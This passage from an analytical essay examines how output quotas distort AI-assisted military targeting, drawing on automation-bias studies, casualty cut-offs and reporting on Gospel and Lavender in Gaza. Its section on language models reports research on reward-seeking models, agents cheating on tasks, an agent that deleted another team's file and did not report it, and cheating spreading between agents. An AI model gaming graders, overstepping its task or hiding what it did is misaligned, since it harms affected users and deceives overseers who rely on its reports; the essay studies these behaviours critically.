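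Those hospitals both neglected unmeasured work and manipulated the measure. For targeting software, neglect is probably the greater risk because it requires no dishonesty. A team can truthfully report that the system now finds twice as many candidate targets without ever checking how many are wrong.

### What the next model learns from

A quota can affect a model through its training data even if the quota is not part of the model's cost function, because a system's outputs may become training examples for its successor.

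The data used to train targeting algorithms can lack negative examples. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a group that promotes military cooperation with Israel, reviewed the May 2021 fighting in Gaza and praised the Israeli military's use of AI. But JINSA (2021) reported that the military lacked data to teach its algorithms what is *not* a target, because nobody had kept records of the possible targets that analysts examined and rejected. JINSA's Blaise Misztal told Brumfiel two and a half years later that he hoped the military had fixed this, but no public source confirms that it did.

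Rejected candidates are valuable because they are the hard cases. Suppose motorcycles make night visits to 90 percent of confirmed weapons stores, 80 percent of the buildings that analysts rejected, and 2 percent of ordinary buildings. A model trained to compare weapons stores with ordinary buildings will treat these visits as strong evidence, because they are 45 times as common at the stores. But they are only 1.1 times as common at the stores as at the rejected buildings, so the model will tend to flag the kind of building that a careful analyst used to reject. Without the rejected cases, the developers also can't estimate precision at any cut-off, so they couldn't produce a table like the one above for their own system.

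This gap is likely in an organisation that counts output, because only approved targets go into the bank and add to somebody's total. Filing a rejected target properly therefore looks like wasted work.

Positive examples can be wrong too. Suppose a military records everyone its strikes kill as a combatant unless someone proves otherwise, much as the American counting rule in Vietnam could include any man of fighting age. In the invented population, a force that struck everyone above a cut-off of 2.0 would kill 1,000 combatants and 2,230 others, and record all 3,230 as combatants. A new model trained on those records would learn to find people who resemble a group in which 69 percent were not combatants. The precision column would also show 100 percent in every row, so anyone who checked whether a lower cut-off did harm would conclude that it did not.

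JINSA describes a "virtuous cycle" in which the Israeli algorithms learned patterns from existing data and became faster at finding similar ones. That description is fair if the labels are accurate, but with labels like these, the cycle would repeat its errors faster.

It is unclear whether any military has retrained a targeting model on strike records of this kind. RUSI found no indication of a process for correcting the Israeli model during operations. If there was none, false labels from the war could not have made the model worse during the war, nor could reports of mistaken strikes have made it better.

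Approvals are another tempting source of labels, because they seem to capture expert judgment and reviewers already produce them every day. A developer might train the system to rank candidates by the chance that a reviewer will accept them. But if reviewers accept 95 percent of correct proposals and 90 percent of wrong ones, an approval carries almost no information about whether a proposal is correct. Of 1,000 proposals, half of them correct, reviewers would approve 925, and 51 percent of those would be correct. The system would learn to favor features that help a proposal pass review, such as a tidy folder or a familiar type of building.

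Training on approvals is also the most likely way for throughput to enter the objective without anyone deciding that it should. For a list of fixed length, ranking targets by their chance of approval maximises the expected number approved, even if no developer has written "more targets" into the cost function.

### Language models and their graders

The scoring models discussed so far do not represent the reviewer. A large language model, which US staffs might use to rank targets, can do so, and could therefore infer what the reviewer wants and produce it.

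Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training reinforces whatever scored well. A model that has learned to do the task and one that has learned to satisfy the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The researchers call the model reward-seeking if both copies follow the grader's stated preference.

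To check the method, the researchers first tried it on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, and on short coding tasks it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more. In conflicts between users and the company's leadership, with no grader involved, the balance changed comparatively little.

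Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when they indicated that it rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The late version's rate before it had read any documents was close to 87 percent, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The gap between its 87 and 9 percent rates showed that its honesty depended heavily on what it believed would score well.

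Released models also cheat on tasks, at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figures for Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1 percent), Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash thus cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, so building a capable model does not inevitably lead to heavy cheating.

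*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario that resembles a throughput problem. An agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The freed space was easy to measure, but the task did not account for the other team's loss.

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still did. If several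 agents shared a record of past target folders, one padded folder that passed review might lead others to pad theirs, affecting more strikes than its own.

Much of this does not apply to the systems armed forces are known to have used. A model that only scores phone records has no beliefs about graders and cannot decide to please one. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested, mainly coding. The o3 versions they studied had not had the safety training a released product gets. Software tasks often come with automatic tests that an agent can read and exploit, whereas a target folder goes to a person. Gray Swan tests public models on civilian tasks, so its percentages don't measure how often a military version would invent evidence.

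The risk becomes more relevant if a contractor trains a language model to write target folders and rewards it when reviewers approve them. The model would then be rewarded for any false claims that reviewers miss, and ordinary testing with the same reviewers could not reveal those errors. A better test, based on Højmark and colleagues' method, would give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether reviewers value accuracy or volume, and check whether the folders change. No armed force has published such a test.

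## How do reviewers and institutions adapt when output is the yardstick?

Reviewers can catch a false claim in a target folder only if they have time to look for it. Suppose a headquarters has twenty reviewers, about the size of an American targeting cell discussed later, and each works one 12-hour shift a day, for a total of 14,400 minutes. They would have 14.4 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and less than three at 5,000.

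The staff in this example is hypothetical. Lawyers, intelligence analysts and weapons specialists also check targets, so the true total may be higher. But the calculation assumes that reviewers never stop for meals, briefings or slow-loading images, and that one person's check is enough. Requiring two reviewers to agree would halve the time available for each check. The calculation also assumes that the work is spread evenly over the day. If the twenty reviewers work in two shifts, only ten are on duty at once, and if half of the day's 1,000 targets arrive within three hours, those ten have 3.6 minutes for each.

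Three minutes may be enough to review a radar transmitting from an empty field, but it is very little time to review a flat where a suspect may be asleep, because the reviewer has to find out who else lives there and how old the information is.

### More staff, fewer targets or quicker checks

If a proper check takes half an hour on average, the twenty reviewers can handle 480 targets a day. A headquarters that wants 5,000 a day can hire more reviewers, accept fewer targets, make the checks shallower, or hand some of the checking to machines.

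Twenty reviewers who spend half an hour on each name can check 480 names a day. Checking every name that carefully would take 209 reviewers, and the unit could hardly train them in the middle of a war. Limiting reviews to 480 a day would work if the staff put the most important targets first, but some real targets would escape and the daily total would fall. Shorter checks require no new reviewers and don't reduce the total. Nobody has to announce them either, so a staff under pressure can drift into them without anyone deciding to. At the 20 seconds reported for some reviews in Gaza, the same twenty people could get through 43,200 names a day.

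Quick checks can still be part of a sensible plan. If the reviewers spend one minute on each of 4,000 routine cases, they have 10.4 minutes for each of the other 1,000. The plan works only if they know in advance which cases are routine. If the targeting software does the sorting, its worst mistakes may be among the cases it marks as routine.

Commanders can also delegate approval. In the RUSI paper *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) expect that in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, Britain would have to pass most decisions to mid-level or even junior commanders. Ministers and senior officers got used to following sensitive strikes closely during slower counter-terrorism campaigns. Delegation shortens the wait for approval but does not add analysts to check the strikes being approved.

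Machines can do some checks well, such as comparing every proposed target with a no-strike list in seconds, and their accuracy does not fall with fatigue. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes machine-learning tools that estimate collateral damage by combining data on urban density with the location of critical infrastructure. The benefit of a checking program depends on whether it has evidence that the program proposing the targets lacked. If 500 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the checker catches 90 percent of the errors, 50 remain. But if 200 of those errors come from an outdated building register that both programs use, the checker will miss all 200. If it still catches 90 percent of the other 300, 230 errors remain.

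### Over-trust and distrust

A reviewer who has enough time may still not use it well. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice in a simple military task. They asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, said to come from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished testing and training.

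Participants changed their answers after 23 percent of recommendations. Those least familiar with AI switched after 19 percent of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 29 percent for those moderately familiar and 22 percent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as distrust among those who know very little about AI, over-reliance among those who know a little more, and better judgement among those who know the most.

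The curve alone does not establish that, because the advice was right about half the time and switching from a wrong answer to a right one also counted. Another result gives the interpretation some support. Among participants who did badly in practice, about half of the changes made on the algorithm's advice were improvements for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. Participants who got every practice round right switched after 18 percent of the algorithm's recommendations, while those who got none right switched after more than 25 percent. Participants learned their practice scores immediately, whereas a targeting reviewer may wait weeks to learn whether an approval was a mistake, or never find out.

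Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians switched about equally often for both.

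The study reports much more distrust than over-trust. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of all the trials analysed and followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent. For civilians, the figures were 45.1 and 9.0 percent. But the distrust figures are probably inflated. The study counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and it describes keeping only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. That should have removed a large share of the rounds, yet the cadets' total of 516 trials is very close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice were kept. If the analysis did include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, it would have counted cadets who kept a correct answer in those rounds as rejecting correct advice.

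The same problem would not explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice. Wrong advice could mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets were right more often in practice (77 percent of the time, against 52 percent), so they probably had more chances to be misled.

It is less clear how far the result extends to a working headquarters. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, and none had a quota. They took the test in 2025, while the civilians took it in 2022, before chatbots became common, so the gap between the groups may partly reflect the date. Kahn and colleagues think the comparison holds because the task does not require technical knowledge, but three more years of using AI could change how people treat its advice. They leave mid-career and senior officers to future research. The earlier surveys they cite found that respondents in some American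 military samples trusted AI in principle but were cautious about how to use and oversee it. Those surveys measured attitudes, not how people respond to a wrong recommendation.

Neither experiment rewarded output, so neither can show how a quota affects reviewers. In the nine-country study, people switched their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. However, relying on advice is reasonable when part of the aircraft is hidden, so this is weak evidence that hurrying makes people defer to it.

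Better software may make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model proposes 5,000 targets a day and is right 99 percent of the time. If twenty reviewers split the work evenly, each handles 250 targets, of which two or three are wrong. A reviewer who approved everything would be right almost every time, but the team would let through 50 mistaken targets a day.

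Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries killed three American or allied airmen, partly because the automated system failed and partly because crews had got used to relying on its automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct information from their ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. A rule requiring reviewers to be more sceptical of machines might have helped in the Patriot accidents but made the Vincennes crew's mistake more likely.

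### Proportionality as a number

A hurried reviewer will tend to rely on whatever is quickest to read, such as an estimate of civilian deaths. Dorsey (2026) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that such estimates encourage armed forces to treat proportionality as a calculation rather than a judgement about the particular case.

In Dorsey's account, attackers first take precautions to reduce harm, then ask whether any harm they still expect is excessive. But once a program estimates eight deaths, staff may start asking whether eight is acceptable before they have finished looking for ways to reduce that number. Faster software produces more estimates and leaves less time to question each one. Planners can also come to regard the harm that commanders approve in one round of targeting as normal in the next.

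The estimate may also leave out important harm. Dorsey notes that the models often omit secondary explosions and longer-term effects, although the law, as the ICRC points out, requires attackers to consider indirect and delayed harm. The screen might show zero expected deaths for a night strike on an electricity substation, even if the strike would cut off power to a hospital.

Dorsey's main example is the American casualty cut-off value, the approval threshold for expected civilian deaths. The United States introduced these values in 2011 and had dropped them from doctrine by 2018, calling them ineffective. Dorsey also mentions reports of a threshold of thirty in the Iraq War, which began in 2003, so the practice may be older than the formal policy. Some cut-offs were as low as zero, and in the campaign against Islamic State they varied with the type of target and the density of the area.

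A cut-off for expected civilian deaths may cause anchoring, the tendency to judge things against the first number given. If the cut-off for referral to a general is ten, a plan expected to kill eight civilians may look moderate, even if waiting until night would reduce the figure to two. A busy staff might also be tempted to revise an estimate from eleven to nine to avoid waiting for the general. Because the cut-off applies to each strike separately, it does not account for the number of strikes. Forty strikes in a day with five expected deaths each would add up to 200 without any being referred.

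Dorsey reports a good reply from the law professor Geoffrey Corn, which is that the cut-offs told commanders when to refer a case upward, not how many deaths the law allowed. A strike below the cut-off still had to be lawful, and one above it needed approval from someone more senior. A cut-off of zero was therefore strict, because even one expected civilian death required higher approval. Sending senior commanders the cases with the most expected harm is a reasonable use of their limited time. Without a cut-off, a junior officer could approve a strike that a general would have stopped.

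The reply explains the rule's purpose, but a protective rule can still anchor the people who use it. How strongly it does so needs testing, because Dorsey relies mainly on general research about bias and on the logic of the tools, not on tests of commanders. Researchers could give officers the same proposed strike with different cut-offs and compare their decisions. Those with access to strike records could also look for estimates bunched just below the cut-off, much as the economists who studied Vietnam checked for hamlet scores bunched at the rounding thresholds.

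Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that AI decision support and proportionality both build on cost-benefit analysis. A rule that compares expected harm with expected advantage leads people to estimate both, with or without a computer. Dorsey would keep commanders' estimates but recommends comparing the harm they predicted with the harm that occurred, which would at least show whether a model regularly underestimates harm.

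### From a hope to a requirement

Reviewers work within procedures that other people set. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation's decision and not from individual automation bias. An organisation that expects thousands of targets a day has a strong reason to write such procedures.

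Several officials have recently quantified that expectation. Two of the figures come from *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A third comes from the Army Times article *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026), and the last from the paper by Tollast and colleagues. The final column applies each figure to the twenty imaginary reviewers.

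| Targets per day | Source | What the figure counts | Status | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | GAO | Targets a US Army team "processed" | Reported from an operation | 262 |
| 5,000 | GAO | The same, with future AI tools | Officials' hope | 2.9 |
| At least 1,500 | Army Times | Targets to develop, keep track of and pass on | A US general's stated need | 9.6 |
| 3,000 | Tollast and colleagues | Targets to identify | A European general's wish | 4.8 |

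None of these figures is a count of targets struck, and only the first, which came from the XVIII Airborne Corps' targeting team, describes something that had already happened. GAO does not define "processed" or attribute the 55 targets to AI. But Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'* (2025), summarising a news story, says the Army uses AI systems to identify 55 targets a day. That makes the 5,000 look like a faster version of something AI was already doing, but corps officials believed the ninety-fold increase would come from tools they did not yet have.

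GAO also reports that, after adopting data-sharing methods from a Pentagon experiment, US Central Command could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. It gives no starting figure or error rate. Both examples appear in a part of the report on efforts that have shown results.

In the report, GAO mainly criticizes the Pentagon for lacking a framework to guide its command-and-control investments and track progress towards its goals. The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for this work in the 2025 budget year, to connect data across its forces and with allies. Yet officials at several regional and specialist commands could not explain how their projects contributed. The Pentagon partly accepted the recommendation to create a framework, and replied that a review process it was still developing could serve that purpose. GAO was not assessing whether the targets were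 correct, and an investment framework would not necessarily measure that. But without agreed measures of progress, a number such as "ten times as many targets" is one of the few results officials can show the committees that fund the work.

The origin of the 3,000 figure is harder to establish. Tollast and colleagues do not name the general or say that the general spoke to them, and a link in their paper suggests the remark came from a March 2026 Economist article. The remark is evidence of one officer's ambition and does not establish a European requirement.

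After an exercise in Europe in early 2026, Brigadier General Steven Carpenter told reporters that American and allied forces needed to handle at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours. He also wanted them to be able to intercept 600 to 1,200 missiles and drones a day, a range based on the scale of attacks in Ukraine. According to Army Times, however, he chose the 1,500 figure to assert dominance and not simply to match the enemy's capabilities. Colonel Jeffrey Pickler took that figure as given, said that processing so many targets was "beyond the human scope", and concluded that the answer was AI and automation. His argument is sound if the forces need to process 1,500 targets a day, but the resulting need for automation isn't evidence that they do.

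Staffing plans can rest on the same assumption. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited research centre, proposes raising targeting capacity more than tenfold "without requiring more human targeteers". If people still had to check every target, they would have less than a tenth of the current time for each one. To keep the present standard, software would have to do most of the checking at least as well as people do now.

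In Britain the pressure has reached suppliers. In March 2026, officials planning the Digital Targeting Web, a programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons, showed slides to industry. Tollast and colleagues quote one goal from the slides, "XX targets in XX time", which suggests that the planners chose a rate as their measure before deciding what the rate should be. According to another slide, legal, ethical and security checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards inherently slow things down because they add steps, which is slightly too strong, since an automatic search of a no-strike list can be quicker than the manual search it replaces. But a company reading the slide could reasonably conclude that a check that takes longer and catches more mistakes would be harder to sell.

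These documents show how a figure an official hopes for could end up in a contract, though none traces a single figure the whole way. An officer could name a large number, planners could use it to argue that people cannot keep up, and buyers could then ask industry for a system that can. If buyers test only whether the system meets the required rate, human reviewers get whatever time is left after it does.

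In a large war, a military has good reason to want to process many targets a day. A Russian combined arms army has thousands of vehicles, weapons and units that might be targets, and Tollast and colleagues estimate that its headquarters alone could account for 40 to 45 targets, including fallback sites. Many of these potential targets would move or transmit only briefly, so a staff that could process 55 a day would miss most of them.

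Even so, more reviewers or faster software would not remove every bottleneck. Radio direction-finding becomes less accurate at long range, and an enemy can set up false transmitters, so staff would often need a drone or satellite to confirm what they had found. There would not be enough drones and satellites to do this every time. One Russian army has 170 drone crews, and hunting them can divert reconnaissance from the supply hubs they depend on. Tollast and colleagues warn that fast, decentralised targeting could wear an enemy down without defeating it.

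## What happened in Gaza when the target bank ran low?

Israel had run out of targets in Gaza before 2023, much as it had in Lebanon in 2006. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), intelligence officers who served in the earlier wars recall that the air force had no targets of military value left after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. The article also gives the number of targets struck in each war.

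| War in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, up to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

In 2019 Israel created a targeting directorate, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to fill the target bank before the next war began, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. Around the same time, an intelligence officer named Yossi Sariel spent a sabbatical year in Washington and wrote *The Human-Machine Team*, published in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, identified the author as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In a passage reproduced by Truthout, Sariel argued that however many people a military assigns to the job, "you still cannot produce enough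 targets per day". He wrote that AI would "blast open" this "human bottleneck".

The argument rests on the assumptions that a war needs more targets per day and that the time people take is pure delay. Some of that time went on checking. The Washington Post reported in a December 2024 investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, that analysts had to confirm each proposed target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it before it entered the bank.

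Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff who chose Sariel to lead Unit 8200, later gave the best-known figures for what the change achieved. He told the Israeli news site Ynet that there had been times when the military created 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". The implied 730-fold increase compares a slow period with a wartime peak. At 50 a year, the military would have needed about a century to find the targets it struck in 2014. His figures also don't show how many of the new targets were worth striking. During the 2021 war the air force struck about 136 targets a day, so the bank would have shrunk even with 100 new ones a day.

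### What Gospel and Lavender reportedly do

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes places as targets. The Post describes it as a system that combines the estimates of hundreds of algorithms, which search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. Developers trained one algorithm to find a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer told the paper that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. A buried rocket launcher is a good target by almost any standard, and an analyst comparing years of photographs could easily miss it.

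Lavender scores how likely a person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, according to three people familiar with it. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could appearing in Hamas files or often changing address and phone number. The war probably made that last clue much less useful, because it had driven 1.7 million people from their homes by late November 2023. Nobody has said publicly whether the military adjusted the scores. A third tool, Where's Daddy, alerts the air force when a marked person enters the family home, according to the London Review of Books.

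The Israeli military denies much of this. It told *The Guardian* in April 2024 that it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026) says that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. Under the procedure it describes, the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

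These accounts conflict on whether Lavender makes predictions, and outsiders cannot settle that without access to the program. The conflict over Gospel may be partly one of emphasis. In November 2023 the military's spokesperson advertised it as a way "to produce targets at a fast pace". The later explanation was that it cannot generate targets "on its own". Both descriptions could be true of the same system if analysts approved its suggestions quickly.

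### The order of 7 October

Hamas attacked Israel on the morning of 7 October 2023, killing up to 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. The *New York Times* investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that at 1 p.m. that day the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to strike the lowest-ranking fighters as well as commanders, and to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five deaths, and rarely ten or more.

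The military holds that any member of Hamas's armed wing is a lawful target, whatever his rank, so the order did not need a new legal category of target. But killing a junior fighter at home usually brings less military advantage than killing a commander, so 20 civilian deaths are much harder to justify as proportionate.

The next evening, another order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials called this a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the *Times* that officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. The limit was fairly tight. The military struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or 537 a day, and at that rate the order allowed strikes to endanger an average of slightly less than one civilian per target. The leadership removed the limit after two days.

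By then the target bank was running low. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used much of it within days. The military responded by finding new targets, adding categories of target and accepting weaker evidence. The new categories included people who changed money for Hamas, and tens of thousands of junior fighters. A few elite units had time to look for senior leaders, but most intelligence units, especially those in infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little time to build a far longer list of targets.

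The *Post*, citing two people familiar with the operation, reports that Gospel quickly supplied hundreds of new targets, which allowed the bombing to continue without a pause. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. On 2 November the military announced that Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets.

The announcement did not specify how many of the 12,000 targets came from Gospel. At Kochavi's rate of 100 a day, Gospel would have produced 2,700 in the first 27 days of the war. The rest must have come from the old bank or other intelligence work, or Gospel must have been much faster than that. Brumfiel reports that the total had passed 22,000 by mid-December.

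### What reviewers still had to check

Most of the evidence about reviews comes from anonymous sources, partly because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. Abraham's account of Lavender relies on six intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) notes that nobody could verify it independently. Kingsley's team interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymously, but also reviewed dozens of military records and confirmed the orders with officers who knew about them. The *Post* spoke to more than a dozen people and obtained documents. Some officers may have spoken to more than one outlet, so agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than it looks.

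The 20-second figure comes from an extract of Abraham's article in Longreads (2024), where one source describes spending about that long on each person, mainly to make sure the target was male. This check can detect when the program has marked a woman by mistake, but not when it has marked a male civilian.

| What the figure describes | Figure | Reported by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction | Two, cut to one | The Washington Post | Two unnamed people |
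| Time spent approving a person marked by Lavender | About 20 seconds | Longreads, from Abraham | One unnamed source |
| Time spent vetting a Gospel or Lavender recommendation | Three minutes to five hours | The Washington Post | Source not specified |
| People marked by Lavender | 37,000 | Fortune, from Abraham | Unnamed officers |
| Share of them marked wrongly | About 10% | Fortune, from Abraham | Unnamed officers |
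| Civilian deaths accepted for a junior member | 15–20 | RUSI, from Abraham | Unnamed officers |
| The same | About 15 | The Washington Post, from the group Breaking the Silence | Soldiers' testimonies |
| The same | Up to 20 | Kingsley | A military order, confirmed by unnamed officers |

The two figures for review time could both be right, because a final approval may take seconds after someone else has spent hours on the file, and because practice differed between units. Some officers told Kingsley that they confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him discussing his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

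The error rate reportedly came from the intelligence unit's own check of a random sample of Lavender's predictions. Ynetnews reports that the unit found 90 percent of them accurate and approved the program for wide use. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there by mistake. The sample size and the unit's method for establishing who was really a militant are unknown. The rate would also apply only to the cut-off the unit tested, as the earlier threshold calculation showed.

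Estimates of civilian harm became cruder too. The military divided Gaza into 620 areas, compared phone use in each with pre-war levels, and usually assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. Seventeen soldiers and officials described this method to Kingsley. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites reports that the system tracked over a million phones, close to the number of active subscriptions before the war. But a phone can be switched off or out of power, and small children rarely have one.

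On 16 November 2023 the military bombed a tunnel in a largely deserted part of Gaza City and hit the Malaka family's house. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. If a quarter of the neighbourhood's residents had stayed, the method would have given an estimate of four people inside. But relatives had moved in, and by the surviving brothers' count 52 people were in the house, at least 42 of whom died.

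Starting in November, American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the method. Eleven officers told Kingsley that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count dead civilians, so the people who used the estimates had almost no way to find out how wrong the estimates were.

### Pressure for targets and lost warnings

Several officers have described pressure to produce more targets. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," one told Abraham, as quoted by Ynetnews. Five told Kingsley that commanders encouraged many officers to propose a certain number of targets each day. A soldier from the targeting directorate told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The soldier's remark is one person's impression of how superiors judged the work. The five officers' accounts are better evidence of a daily number,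 but none of these accounts shows what happened to an officer who fell short.

The *London Review of Books* quotes a reservist, under the pseudonym David, who had volunteered for a surveillance unit that did not choose targets. When the war began, it became a targeting unit, and people it had been watching became possible targets, many of whom had no part in Hamas's military operations. David said his commander needed "some kind of success" so that military leaders would support the unit's work. "They wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards," he said.

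One intelligence officer told Abraham that the air force used unguided bombs on junior fighters to avoid spending expensive ones on "garbage targets". Each of these strikes still added one to the daily total.

The dispute over quality had begun years before the war. An internal audit found that language software was less accurate than a human officer and missed important slang. Hamas members often called a bomb a *batikh*, or watermelon, and the software could not tell these conversations from those about fruit. Some commanders also worried that senior leaders could not tell from the reports they received whether a finding had come from an algorithm or a person. A former senior official told the *Post*, "I'm not even sure the person preparing the report knew the difference."

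Under Sariel, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, 60 percent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier. Two former senior leaders said these changes had eroded the unit's "culture of warning", in which even junior analysts could bypass their superiors to alert top commanders. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans to break through the border could not get a meeting with the unit's commanders in time.

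The two leaders consider the focus on technology a major reason why the attack surprised Israel. They may be right, but they were speaking after a disaster that many people wanted to blame on someone else, and intelligence services missed attacks long before they had AI. It is documented that a person found the plans but could not get others to take them seriously. The unit already had the information it needed, so more targets would not have helped.

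### The military's reply and Sylvia's doubts

The military told the *Post* that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". This is plausible for a fixed list of targets, since software can sift more intelligence than an analyst can. But the list changed, and the military has published no comparison of error rates with and without the tools.

Blaise Misztal of JINSA offers a broader defence, arguing that finding enemy forces faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. So far, Gaza is poor evidence for this. *Iron Swords* (Férey and Néron-Bancel, 2025), a military analysis from the French research institute Ifri, describes the war as the longest in Israel's history. A slower campaign might have lasted even longer. Férey and Néron-Bancel credit the Israeli military with tactical agility but find that it failed to understand Hamas.

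Lawyers are meant to provide another check. Lieber Institute's *Inside IDF Targeting* explains that specialists in the law of war review each proposed target and flag possible proportionality problems. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, doubts that they could examine every strike rigorously when there were hundreds a day. In September 2025, after the former chief of staff Herzi Halevi spoke about the legal advisers' role, the Israeli human rights lawyer Michael Sfard called them "rubber stamps", according to TRT Balkan.

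Sylvia at first doubted the claims about AI. After the first reports on Gospel, he argued in *Israel's Targeting AI* that even Israel was unlikely to have a system that could weigh many kinds of evidence, create a finished target and estimate civilian deaths. He thought it more likely that software pointed out patterns and people created the targets. He reasoned that commanders would want several people to cross-check each target, which would use up some of the time saved.

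In his July 2024 article for RUSI, Sylvia wrote that the later reports on Lavender had challenged many of his assumptions, though nobody could fully test them without access to the systems. In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (2025), he concludes that the military used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. His early doubts about the software may still be sound, but he seems to have overestimated how much checking commanders would insist on, and an unsophisticated program is more dangerous if people check it less.

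### Software or orders?

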